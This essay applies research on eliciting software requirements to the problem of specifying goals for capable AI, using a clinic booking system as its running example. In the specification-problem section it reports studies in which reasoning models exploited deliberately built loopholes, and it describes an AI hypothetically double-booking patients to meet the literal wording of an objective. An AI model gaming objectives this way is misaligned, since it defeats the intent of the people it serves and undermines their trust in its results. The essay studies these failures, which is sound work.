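# What research on eliciting software requirements suggests about setting goals for more capable AI

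## Clients, analysts and the problem of saying what is wanted

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a piece of software is for. People who commission software usually know their own trade but little about programming, while the people who build it usually know programming but little about the client's trade. Somebody has to work out between them what the software should do, write it down precisely enough to build from, and later check that the result does what is needed. In *Requirements Engineering*, a 2000 survey of the field, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe this as discovering a system's purpose, and they measure a system's success mainly by how well it meets that purpose. They prefer the computer scientist Pamela Zave's definition, which starts with the "real-world goals" behind software before turning to its functions and constraints.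 By the early 1990s researchers were treating the subject as a field of its own, with regular international conferences.

Research on eliciting software requirements is also useful outside software. It amounts to a long record of people who want something they cannot build themselves and who depend on others who know things they do not. Anyone who gives a large task to a capable AI system is in a similar position.

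### A clinic orders an appointment system

Suppose the manager of a small clinic with four doctors, a nurse and a receptionist wants software to replace the paper diary at the front desk. Too many patients miss their appointments, so the doctors are idle one hour and late the next, and people who fall ill overnight cannot get a slot that day. She hires a small software firm, which sends someone to talk to her while two programmers stay at the office.

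The manager is the *client*, the person or organisation that wants a piece of work done and must live with the result. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook use the word only for whoever pays, and they distinguish clients from the users who work with the system every day. At the clinic the main users are the receptionist and the patients, and the manager either speaks for them or lets someone ask them. The visitor from the firm is the *analyst*, who finds out what the client needs and turns it into something buildable. The analyst looks for *requirements*, which are conditions in the world that the client needs to be true, whether or not anyone has written them down. One of the manager's requirements, which doesn't mention software, is that patients who cannot come cancel early enough for someone else to take the slot.

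*Elicitation* is the work of finding out requirements by asking, observing or showing trial versions. At this stage the manager knows why she wants the system and roughly how the clinic runs. The analyst knows what software can do and how to conduct an interview, but may have little *domain knowledge*, meaning knowledge of the client's field. Neither of them knows that the receptionist leaves 11:40 blank every day because by then somebody will have walked in with a feverish child. She has never mentioned it because, to her, that is just how to keep a diary. Keeping the slot free is an *unstated need*, a requirement the client has not voiced because people take it for granted, find it hard to put into words, have forgotten it or have not yet thought of it.

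Part of the receptionist's skill may also be *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but does not or cannot easily put into words. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook warn that, for this reason, what experts say may not match what they do. They also prefer the word "elicitation" to "capture", because "capture" suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. So besides interviewing people, analysts watch them work, ask experts to think aloud during a task, or show people a rough prototype and see what they object to.

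Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, observes that when people are asked what they need, they often describe how they think the new system should work. For example, the manager tells the analyst that she wants text-message reminders. She may want them, but she needs to keep slots from going to waste, and reminders are her guess at how to do that.

The analyst then writes a *specification*, a description of how the system should behave. Easterbrook, following the software engineer Michael Jackson, holds that a specification can refer only to things at the boundary between the machine and the world, which the machine can sense or bring about. Software can't sense whether a patient intends to turn up, but it can send a message and register a reply. So the analyst writes that the system will text the number on file 24 hours before each appointment and free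 the slot if the patient answers "no".

That sentence serves the manager's requirement only if texts to the number on file reach the patient. This is a *domain assumption*, a belief about the system's surroundings that must be true for a system that meets its specification to also meet the requirement. Suppose many older patients gave the clinic a landline number or a daughter's mobile number. The receptionist could have told the analyst this. The manager reads the draft and approves it because nothing in it would make her think about whose phone numbers are on file.

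The programmers know the code but know the clinic only through the document, so they guess where it leaves gaps. The manager's knowledge becomes useful again once there is something on a screen to react to. Easterbrook notes that users who see an early prototype tend to request things they had never thought of asking for. He concludes that describing the problem separately from the solution is worth the effort, even though nobody can fully do it in practice.

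### Checking against the specification, and checking against the need

On delivery day the programmers can show that the system sends each message 24 hours ahead and frees the slot if the patient replies "no". Engineers call this *verification*, which means checking the product against its specification. The system can pass every such test while patients miss as many appointments as before. *Validation* means checking that a specification or a product is what the client needs. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished the two with a pair of questions that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

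Easterbrook divides verification into checking that the program satisfies its specification and checking that the specification would deliver the stated requirements if the stated assumptions held. If the statements are precise enough, both checks are objective and a machine could in principle do them. Engineers already automate much of the first through software tests and formal proofs. Validation means checking whether anyone has missed a requirement or misunderstood a relevant fact about the domain. Easterbrook calls this inherently subjective because people can disagree about what is true. That seems slightly too strong, since whether a landline receives text messages is a matter of fact. The harder part is that the manager has no list of which facts to check.

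His main example, also from Jackson, is an aircraft that must be able to engage reverse thrust on the runway but never in the air. Control software cannot directly sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so a standard design relies on pulses from wheel sensors and assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the ground. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook says this failure was a major factor among several. Testing the software against its specification could not have exposed the fault, because the specification itself rested on the false assumption.

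Nuseibeh and Easterbrook draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observation can refute a theory but never prove it, to suggest that the person validating a set of requirements should look for faults in them, as a software tester would. At the clinic, that might mean sending a test message to fifty patients and counting the replies before anyone writes code. They also point out a social difficulty that no test message will resolve, which is that the people concerned may want different things. If one doctor wants quiet Friday afternoons and the receptionist wants those hours for patients who dread the weekend, the manager has to choose between them.

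### An AI system as analyst and builder

Suppose that instead of hiring a firm, the manager describes what she wants to an AI system, which questions her, writes the specification, then writes and tests the code. Suppose also that it knows more than she does about almost every general subject relevant to the job, including medicine, software, and the law on scheduling and patient records. The human analyst, by contrast, shared some of her ignorance of medicine and could ask naive questions without embarrassment.

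This is close to present practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much they can do on their own by a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on tasks with checkable answers, recent models can finish work that takes a human about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A booking system for four doctors probably takes a programmer longer than a week, but at that rate models will soon be able to finish tasks of that length.

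The qualifier "with checkable answers" matters for the manager. METR also asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use in their research, and according to Faisal the staff judged none of them good enough. These staff were real clients, since they would have had to use the evaluations. But METR had only a few such tasks, and the result doesn't show whether the models misunderstood what the researchers wanted or understood it and designed badly. An earlier test is a little more informative. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had evaluated had solved before. The model solved some of those, but it also made mistakes that were more an analyst's than a programmer's. It occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures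 of success to pursue.

The manager still has purposes that the system lacks. She wants sick people to see a doctor the same day, but she might instead have wanted the clinic to earn more per doctor, which would call for a different system. Medical knowledge does not settle which goal to choose. She also has preferences about trade-offs, such as whether a same-day slot for an urgent case is worth three more days' wait for somebody's routine check. A well-informed system can report what other clinics do and estimate the effect of each policy, but it cannot look up how much those effects matter to her.

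The manager has less of an advantage in knowing local facts. An AI system with access to the old diary could notice that 11:40 is always blank in the morning and always taken by noon, and might guess the reason sooner than a human analyst would. But the diary doesn't mention the nurse's plan to leave in March, or the family that refuses to see one of the doctors. The more records and conversations the system can access, the fewer of these facts only the manager can supply.

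However, better information does not give the system the authority to decide. Suppose it correctly predicts that a fee for missed appointments would fill the idle hours, and that the manager would agree to one if asked. The decision is still hers, or hers and the doctors', because they will have to answer to the patients for it.

### The specification problem

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, face a similar difficulty to the manager's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines specification, validation and verification in its glossary much as Boehm and Easterbrook do. The *specification problem* is how to define an objective that captures what people intend, including the constraints that matter to them. Song and colleagues point out that even a person with fixed and well-defined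 preferences can get unacceptable results from a system that optimises rigidly for the literal wording of an objective. Real preferences are harder to work from, because they shift with time and context and sometimes contradict each other.

In this literature, a specification includes both written instructions and the examples and rewards developers train a model on, long before any user types a request. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states the problem mathematically. Let *G* be everything people want from a model, and *M* the objective that training maximises. A learning algorithm needs *M* as an explicit mathematical function, but high-level human goals are hard to express as one, so the paper treats *M* ≠ *G* as inevitable.

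That is plausible, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that such an inequality does not by itself establish a significant defect, and that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. If a rule gave every possible timetable exactly twice the manager's own score, all its scores would differ from hers, but it would still pick the timetable she likes best. The problem arises when the rule gives the highest score to a timetable she would reject. For example, if she asks for the largest possible share of doctors' hours with a patient booked, a system can comply by booking two patients into every slot, which fills the hours but leaves patients waiting.

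In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this *specification gaming*, meaning that a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates the intention behind them. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most settings. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring results, substantially raised the rate. Countermeasures applied at the time of use lowered it but did not eliminate it. The researchers built in the loopholes deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence that models will use a loophole than of how often a clinic manager's request contains one.

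The comparison with the software firm is also looser for gaming. A programmer who read "fill as many hours as possible" would probably call the manager before double-booking the whole week. If an AI system double-books it, the cause may be her wording, the system's training or an error in execution, and she can't tell which from the schedule alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions against automatically blaming the objective.

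The manager therefore has to worry about both how well she can direct the system and how well she can check work she could not have done herself. She directs it through her initial instructions, her answers to its questions and her corrections to its drafts. She may be good at one and poor at the other. She could explain her needs well and never notice that the finished software stores patient records in a way the law forbids. Or she could give a very vague brief and still see, within a morning at the front desk, that the 11:40 gap has gone. The AI system can write and run its own tests against the specification, but someone still has to think of asking the older patients whether they are getting their reminders.

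## Why clients cannot fully state what they need

The clinic manager approved a specification that would send text messages to landlines, because nothing in the draft made her think about whose numbers were on file. In their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a formula that helps to locate this kind of mistake by showing how domain assumptions, specifications and requirements are related. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, treats their account as the field's default view.

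### Assumptions, specification and requirement

The relation is

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the set of domain assumptions, S the specification and R the requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that whatever stands to its right follows by proof from whatever stands to its left. If the assumptions are true and the system behaves as specified, the requirements must hold.

Suppose the clinic's doctors also do minor surgery, such as removing moles. Blood thinners can make patients bleed badly during even a small operation, so a doctor should review each patient's medication first. The manager wants the booking software to help with this.

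- R: No patient on blood thinners has minor surgery without a medication review.
- S: When someone books minor surgery, the software checks the patient's medication list. If it finds a blood thinner, it holds the booking until a doctor records a review.
- K: The medication list is complete.

A proof of R starts with any patient on blood thinners who has had minor surgery at the clinic. The list is complete, so it includes the drug, and the software found it and held the booking until a doctor recorded a review. This argument also assumes that doctors record only reviews they have carried out, and that nobody has surgery without a booking. If a doctor sometimes removes a mole at the end of an ordinary appointment because the patient is already there, the software does not run its check for that surgery. Both assumptions belong in K, and an analyst who tries to write out the argument has a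 fair chance of noticing them.

Now suppose that some patients get prescriptions elsewhere. A hospital cardiologist puts a man on a blood thinner in March, nobody at the clinic adds it to his list, and in April he books to have a mole removed. The software checks the list, finds no blood thinner and confirms the booking. It has met S, but R fails because K was false. Tests against the specification would not reveal this, just as they would not have revealed the problem at Warsaw.

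In Zave and Jackson's account, which Jureta quotes in full, requirements work is finished when five conditions hold. First, the client must have accepted every requirement, and the requirements together must express "all the customer's desires" for the project. Second, someone must have checked that each domain assumption is true. Third, the specification must describe only the boundary between machine and world, as Easterbrook also held, without constraining the surroundings or referring to the future. Fourth, someone must have proved that the domain assumptions and the specification together imply the requirements. Fifth, someone must have proved that the assumptions and the specification do not contradict each other, because in classical logic a contradiction would imply every requirement.

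A computer could in principle check the two proofs. But no proof can establish that the list of requirements is complete, and the manager can't easily judge this either, because she can read and agree with every line without noticing that one is missing.

Berry points out in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that whether the formula holds is an empirical question, because assumptions and requirements are about the real world. The formula can make this look more like a matter of logic than it is. One of his examples is a program that picks out images containing stop signs. Given 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a sign, it returns 400, including 190 of the 200 with signs. That is useful if people then remove the false alarms and use the remaining images to train another system. In a driverless car, nobody has time to remove them, so the same program would keep braking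 for signs that aren't there and might cause rear-end collisions. Its scores would be identical in both settings, so you need facts about the setting to judge whether they are good enough.

Even the words in the formula must be tied to things in the world. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) repeats a short dialogue by Zave and Jackson in which one engineer, Able, writes a rule implying that everyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enrol. "But that's what I mean by student!" says Able. Able meant the rule as a definition, which can't be false, but Baker took it as a factual claim about a university. The paper uses the exchange to argue that formal notation achieves little until people agree what its terms refer to. The same thing could happen at the clinic with "blood thinner". The manager may mean the strong drugs that cardiologists prescribe, while a doctor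 would include the daily aspirin that many patients buy themselves and wouldn't think to report.

### What a knowledgeable AI system could supply

An AI system with broad medical and technical knowledge could write most of S without help. It could draft the rule, list the relevant drugs under all their brand names and check the proof.

It could also supply part of K. It would know general facts, such as that blood thinners make bleeding more dangerous, that people with heart disease often see hospital specialists, and that medication lists go out of date. General medical knowledge can't settle local facts, such as whether this hospital writes to this clinic, how long its letters wait before someone enters them, or whether one of the four doctors removes moles without a booking. But general knowledge does help identify which local facts to doubt. A system that knows how often patients have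 two prescribers has a reason to ask about it, which a programmer with no medical background might not. It then needs an answer from the clinic or access to the hospital's records.

Such a system can easily propose a general safety rule like R, and the doctors would presumably agree to it at once. But it is up to them and the manager to decide how much delay to accept for it, as with the clinic's other trade-offs.

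The division of labour also matters. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Programmers at the software firm who work only from such a specification could be unaware of the assumption about the list. An AI system that interviews the manager and then writes the code can consider K throughout. It might notice, for instance, that the "last updated" date is two years old in half the patient records.

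### Adding preferences and provisional conclusions

Zave and Jackson's relation can't rank two adequate systems. One specification might hold the booking and alert a doctor within the hour, while another holds it until the doctors' weekly meeting. Both satisfy the relation because both guarantee the review, but under the second a patient might wait six days for no good reason.

Jureta (2008), in *Essays in Information Management*, lists this among several defects. The relation makes satisfaction all or nothing and every requirement compulsory, whereas clients have some wishes they would give up if necessary. Jureta developed a replacement with John Mylopoulos and Stéphane Faulkner, based on what people express when they talk to an analyst. This may be a belief ("the hospital sends us a letter"), a desire ("reviews should happen before surgery"), an intention ("the nurse will phone them")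 or an attitude ("I'd rather we didn't interrupt the doctors"). Zave and Jackson's K, R and S correspond roughly to beliefs, desires and intentions. Jureta adds attitudes, which either mark something as optional or rank one thing above another.

In the simplified notation of Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, the new relation is roughly

K, P |~ G, Q, A

K still stands for domain assumptions. P, the set of plans for what the system and the people around it will do, replaces the specification. Jureta splits requirements into goals G and qualities Q, and A stands for attitudes. Mylopoulos, in *The Logic of Requirements*, gives everyday examples: an assumption that stores are closed on Sundays, a goal that a meeting gets scheduled, a quality that scheduling takes no more than a day, and a preference for mornings. The analyst now looks for plans that satisfy everything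 compulsory, as many optional items as feasible, and the client's preferences as well as possible.

Some qualities are too vague to check directly. If a client says that booking a flight should be convenient, people will disagree about what counts as convenient. Jureta calls such a wish a *softgoal*, and requires the analyst to find a measurable approximation and justify the choice. His example is the number of screens a customer clicks through. Six might be just tolerable and fewer would be better, but with fewer than three each form becomes too long. He adds that the approximation holds only until someone learns that customers mind only the length of the form. This is close to the gap between *M* and *G* in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, except that here the analyst must argue for the substitute measure and drop it when the argument fails.

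The symbol |~ marks the other change. Ordinary proof is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, but learning more about a clinic can cancel one. On Monday the analyst has good reason to think the medication list is complete, and concludes that the check will catch everyone. On Tuesday the nurse mentions the cardiologist. If the analyst simply adds the nurse's remark to K, then K contradicts itself, and in classical logic every requirement still follows from it. *Defeasible* inference lets the analyst hold a conclusion until something defeats it, as the nurse's remark does here. In practice a sensible analyst would correct K anyway, so the change mostly brings the theory into line with what people already do.

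The new relation is more realistic, but it requires more from the client. The manager now has to say which wishes she would give up, how she ranks the rest, and which preference takes priority when two conflict. Jureta admits it was unclear how to elicit attitudes. Kaindl and Ferdigg doubt that clients will normally supply measurable qualities at the outset, and think deriving them is part of the work. They also note that the goals in the formula all belong to people. A very capable AI system might form its own goals while running, and neither version of the relation covers those.

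### Kinds of unstated need

Leaving things unsaid is normally sensible. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that tacit knowledge lets people communicate without spelling everything out, as long as they share an understanding of what they leave out. The receptionist and the nurse can work together all morning in half-sentences, but problems start when one of them talks the same way to an analyst who doesn't share that understanding.

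Donald Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) adds the class he missed. An *unknown known* is something the client knows but the analyst never hears. The first four rows of the table list the four ways the paper says this can happen. In the last two rows, the client lacks the knowledge too.

| Kind | Case at the clinic | What might bring it out |
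|---|---|---|
| Kept back on purpose | A doctor hides that he removes moles without a booking, because the manager has forbidden it | Comparing the surgical supplies used with the operations booked |
| Left out by accident | The receptionist doesn't mention that hospital letters wait two weeks in a tray, since she thinks this has nothing to do with software | Asking how a new drug gets onto the list |
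| Hard to put into words | The nurse can tell from a phone call who won't turn up, but can't explain how | Listening to calls with her and comparing cases |
| Held without realising it | The receptionist gives nervous patients the first slot of the day and would deny having a rule | Watching her work, or studying the old diary |
| Known unknown | The manager knows that she has no idea how many patients get prescriptions elsewhere | Asking a sample of patients |
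| Unknown unknown | Nobody at the clinic has heard that the rules on consent for minor surgery are about to change | Consulting the regulator or a lawyer |

Sawyer and colleagues say that keeping a secret fits at least one current definition of tacit knowledge, although it isn't tacit in the everyday sense. The framework by Gervasi and colleagues is more exact, separating whether knowledge is relevant to the project, whether the client can recall it, can express it, and did express it, and whether the analyst took it in. Knowledge can meet some of these conditions and not others. The nurse draws on her skill every day but can't express it, while the receptionist could easily describe the tray of letters but hasn't.

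In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi applied this framework to 34 staged interviews. The same analyst interviewed eleven experts from fields such as art history and health care, and seven software engineers, about their ideas for new systems. The researchers collected 232 fragments of speech that the analyst had found ambiguous, and most of these led to something the client had not yet conveyed. One client wanted an app to show a bus's location on a map as well as how long it would take to arrive. The analyst couldn't see the point of the map and asked about it. The client wanted to know whether traffic was delaying the bus, so that he could leave and travel some other way.

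With the domain experts, 61% of the ambiguous fragments led to tacit knowledge about the client's field and 15% to tacit requirements. With the software engineers, the figures were 12% and 59%. Another 12% of fragments from the experts and 16% from the engineers led to unknown unknowns. The researchers classified the fragments themselves and offer the numbers to illustrate their theory, not as evidence for it. The numbers also cover only what came to light when someone noticed a misunderstanding, so they don't measure how much stayed hidden.

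Misunderstandings are most dangerous when nobody notices them. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said she would like "something that can change". The analyst assumed she meant the speed and moved on. She meant the direction, which became clear only because she later said something that didn't fit the analyst's interpretation. An analyst who finds a plausible reading for everything has no reason to ask. A very knowledgeable AI system may be more likely to make this mistake than a puzzled human, since it can usually think of a plausible reading. But it might also know enough to think of several and ask which is right.

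Even an alert analyst can't learn everything by asking, because a client can't report a habit she has never noticed. In *Knowns and unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) describe how DNV, a maritime services company, went about renewing an information system for its expert surveyors. They drew on nine interviews with users and developers and more than 80 hours of watching prospective users work, and concluded that observation is costly but uncovers essential information. Their experience report covers only one company and doesn't establish how much a longer series of interviews would have found.

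### Is the need there before anyone asks?

All of this assumes that the client already has a goal and that the difficulty lies in eliciting it. Such a goal is a *latent intent*, which good questions could recover. A client may instead form the goal while exploring options or looking at results, in which case it is a *constructed intent*. When the manager says "I'll know it when I see it", it is unclear whether she has a standard in mind that she can't describe or has yet to form one.

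An interview by Ferrari and colleagues shows how hard it can be for clients to identify their main goal. A physician wanted software that would predict a patient's disease from symptoms, including skin symptoms. He said the main problem was that general practitioners sent too many patients to dermatologists, and he and the analyst agreed to make solving it the goal. But when giving examples, he described doctors who had prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said the main goal was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition might be severe, not to reduce unnecessary visits.

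The client may have cared about severe cases all along and only then found the words. He may also have settled on that goal because the analyst had just made him reconcile two complaints. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the conversation with him several times, with the questions in a different order, to see whether he always arrived at the same goal. Nobody can do that with one person. The researchers class the goal as an unknown unknown, which doesn't settle which explanation is right.

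Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, goes further and argues that many projects may have few real requirements or none. He reports at least three projects, which he had observed or taken part in, whose supposed requirements turned out on inspection to be goals, design decisions or items on a wish list. His argument starts from a definition of a requirement as a feature that a system must have in order to achieve a goal. Suppose *n* possible designs would achieve goal *g*, and design *i* has the set of features *F<sub>i</sub>*. The requirements are then whatever all the designs have in common:

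R<sub>g</sub> = F<sub>1</sub> ∩ F<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ F<sub>n</sub>

If the designs that could achieve a goal have nothing in common, the goal has no requirements. Suppose the manager wants to keep doctors from sitting idle. Text reminders might achieve this, but so might abolishing most appointments and seeing patients in the order they arrive. The reminder system needs phone numbers and a diary, and the walk-in system needs neither. Sending reminders was therefore never a requirement, even if the manager insisted that it was.

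Ralph's other point is that even if every workable design shares some feature, nobody can be sure of that without having thought of every workable design. He imagines a company writing a careful specification for antivirus software until someone at the review asks why the company doesn't just switch to an operating system with fewer viruses. He also worries that people who read the word "requirement" stop looking for alternatives. He bases this on psychological research into anchoring and fixation, and does not test it on software teams.

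*The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) makes the same argument about passwords and fingerprints. If either is enough to identify users, neither is required. The paper also cites studies in which requirements specifications did not drive the decisions of professional designers in several fields. These studies give the argument limited support, since designers might ignore specifications only because the specifications are bad.

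Ralph's challenges seem to depend on his unusual definition, though he says they don't. His "goal" is a change that someone wants in the environment, which is very nearly what Zave and Jackson call a requirement. In Zave's summary of their position, the environment "is the only thing" that requirements are about. On their account, unsurprisingly, many specifications can satisfy the same R, and a demand for text reminders belongs in S from the start. So Ralph gives good grounds for distrusting a client's list of features, but he doesn't show that no goal lies behind it, and he needs the goal *g* to state his argument. He also concedes that his definition leaves out preferences, and that one credible informant may be enough to justify a requirement, for example by saying that the board will never approve anything that doesn't run on an iPhone.

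Some needs exist before anyone discusses them, which is the best reply to both Ralph and the constructed view. A patient on blood thinners will bleed more whether or not the manager has thought about it, and whatever booking system she buys. Laws are similar. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed a mechanical engineer at a public research institution who wanted software to help him order components. He said that a recent rule required him to contact every seller of a component. The analyst thought this sounded impossible, asked more, and learned that the engineer didn't know what the rule said, though it still applied to him and would apply to any design he chose.

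This reply is convincing for safety, law and physics, but it covers less than it may seem to. The rule can require the engineer to show that he got a good deal without settling how much of his week he should spend on it. The requirement also existed without being a latent intent of the engineer's. He had no hidden knowledge of the rule for a skilled interviewer to draw out, and the researchers concluded that the project needed the text of the rule or someone who knew it.

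### How far questioning can go

If the manager's goals are latent, questioning can in principle uncover all of them, and a need that surfaces after delivery is one that somebody failed to ask about. Experimenters who score interviews by coverage, the share of a reference list that a session recovers, more or less have to take this view, because someone must write the list before the session starts.

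If she constructs her goals, more questions eventually stop helping because she has no answer yet. She can't say how long a routine patient should wait so that an urgent one can be seen sooner until she sees what a week looks like under each policy, and she may change her mind after living with one for a month. This is a problem for Jureta's version of the relation, in which the analyst collects attitudes during development and, as Jureta says, assumes that they represent how people will judge the system later. If she is constructing her goals, the analyst's questions also help to shape them. She may settle on filling the idle doctors' hours if the analyst begins with those doctors, or on keeping some of their hours free if the analyst begins with the feverish child at 11:40. An AI system that can quickly build three trial timetables gives her much more to react to than an interview would,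 but it also chooses which three she sees.

For novel products, the constructed view seems closer to the truth. Ferrari and colleagues think the unknown unknown requirements in their interviews with software engineers probably arose because the products were new, so neither side could know in advance what would be needed. One client wanted a device that counted his swimming strokes per lap. He did not say that it should detect when he turned round until the analyst wondered how it would determine the length of a lap.

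For the blood-thinner rule, neither view of the manager's intentions helps much, because she doesn't know the facts that matter. The analyst has to compare the clinic's medication lists with the hospital's, or phone some patients and ask what they take. Asking the manager could even do harm, because if she replies in good faith that the list is complete, the analyst has a reason to stop looking.

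## Experiments on interviews, prototypes and reviews

The clinic manager can leave out requirements for half a dozen reasons, and an analyst has several ways to find them besides asking directly. Researchers have compared these methods in experiments since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, someone plays the client, an analyst has a limited time to find out what the client needs, and the researchers count how many requirements the analyst finds.

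### What the client does

In an *open interview* the manager talks about whatever seems important to her, and the analyst asks questions as they come to mind. In a *structured interview* she answers questions that the analyst prepared beforehand, which may cover subjects she would never have brought up.

Other techniques set her or her staff a less familiar task. In *laddering*, the analyst builds a tree from the answers, asking the receptionist what kinds of appointment there are, then what kinds of urgent appointment, until she runs out of distinctions. In *card sorting*, she sorts cards, each naming a type of patient, into piles and explains what the cards in each pile have in common. If she puts diabetics in the same pile as small children, the analyst may learn that neither can sit in the waiting room through lunch. In *thinking aloud*, or protocol analysis, she fills in tomorrow's page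 of the diary and says what she is thinking as she does it. In *prototyping*, the analyst shows people a trial version and they react to it.

Burge's *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* lists all these among the methods for getting knowledge from people, and groups the methods both by the kind of interaction and by the kind of knowledge they obtain, such as procedures, goals or classifications. The second grouping is a reason to be careful with overall rankings of the methods. Card sorting, for example, should be good at revealing categories, but it probably wouldn't reveal that hospital letters wait in a tray for two weeks.

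### Interviews against the specialised techniques

In 2008, Dieste, Juristo and Shull observed in *Understanding the Customer* that practitioners still relied mainly on interviewing clients and showing them prototypes. The experiments mostly support their reliance on interviews.

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, combined the available studies and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter, and drawing up intermediate representations during the session brought no significant benefit. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, report that the review kept 26 of 564 publications, which contained 30 studies.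 Those studies tested 43 techniques, used 50 outcome measures and produced 100 results, from which the reviewers derived 17 general findings.

Ideally the reviewers would have run a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several experiments into one estimate of an effect's size. That requires at least two experiments that test the same thing, with the number of people, average score and variance for each group. Without the variance, reviewers can't tell whether a difference of five requirements is large or within the ordinary spread between people. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, explain that experiments in software engineering rarely meet these conditions. Researchers who repeat an experiment usually change the task or the participants, and many papers omit variances or even averages.

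So the reviewers used something close to vote counting, tallying how many studies support a finding, oppose it or detect no difference. They also had to decide which techniques were similar enough to count together. One study compared interviews with laddering. Another compared "free elicitation", which is what marketing researchers call an interview, with "hierarchical dichotomization", which resembles laddering except that every branch splits in two. The reviewers treated these as the same comparison. That seems reasonable, but such a tally shows only which technique tends to perform better, not by how much.

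On this evidence, interviews did best overall, and laddering was almost as good but harder to apply. Sorting and thinking aloud did worse. Few studies support each finding. For example, two studies found that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting, and one detected no difference. For their update, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos obtained 13 more publications and found nine useful, but only three of the nine contributed to the findings. Those three were enough to overturn an earlier finding that interviews and laddering take equally long. Davis and colleagues called their results preliminary because hardly anyone had replicated the studies.

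Not every comparison favours interviews. In 1995 Kiris had postgraduates draw knowledge out of librarians and pilots by interviewing them, having them think aloud or mapping their concepts. The completeness of the knowledge they gathered differed significantly between libraries and flying, but not between techniques.

The scoring may also favor interviews. Most of these experiments count items, and in half an hour an interviewer can cover the whole clinic, while a receptionist who thinks aloud gets through one page of the diary. The analyst might still learn about 11:40 from that page, so it makes sense to combine techniques. *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software* (Sherlock and Rugg, 2003), a study of how people justify the design of web pages, found that laddering and self-report together brought out issues that either technique alone would probably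 have missed.

### What a trial version draws attention to

Prototypes are missing from this ranking. All 17 findings concern interviews, laddering, sorting and thinking aloud, so an analyst can't use them to judge whether an hour on a mock-up would be more useful than another hour of questions.

A small study of trams suggests why the answer may depend on the mock-up. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) describes how Engelbrektsson (2002) ran four focus groups about the design of a new tram. Some groups visited a real tram and others saw slides of people using one. The slides prompted more comments about the entrance and doors than the real tram did. Engelbrektsson thought this was probably because some pictures made the steep steps look alarming.

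With only four groups, this remains a hypothesis, but it is plausible and applies to software. If the clinic's analyst shows the manager a screen full of reminder messages, the manager will have opinions about the messages but is less likely to remark that the screen has no place to record whether a phone number is a landline. An analyst who wants feedback on a particular feature should show that feature.

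### Which questions to ask

Researchers have also compared kinds of interview question. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) asked users what they wanted from an online grocery shop, giving each user one of three sets of prompts. One set worked through "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why". Another followed a theoretical model of how people structure knowledge. The third set, which the researchers devised themselves from a model of the elicitation process, drew out the most requirements.

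Aranda, Dieste and Juristo report that there were 45 participants and that the plain question words did worst. They attribute this to how abstract such questions are, contrasting "Who uses the system?" with "What would your customers want the system to do?" However, the best prompts did not produce requirements from a significantly wider range of categories. At the clinic, they could draw out ten more wishes about reminders and still nothing about the hospital.

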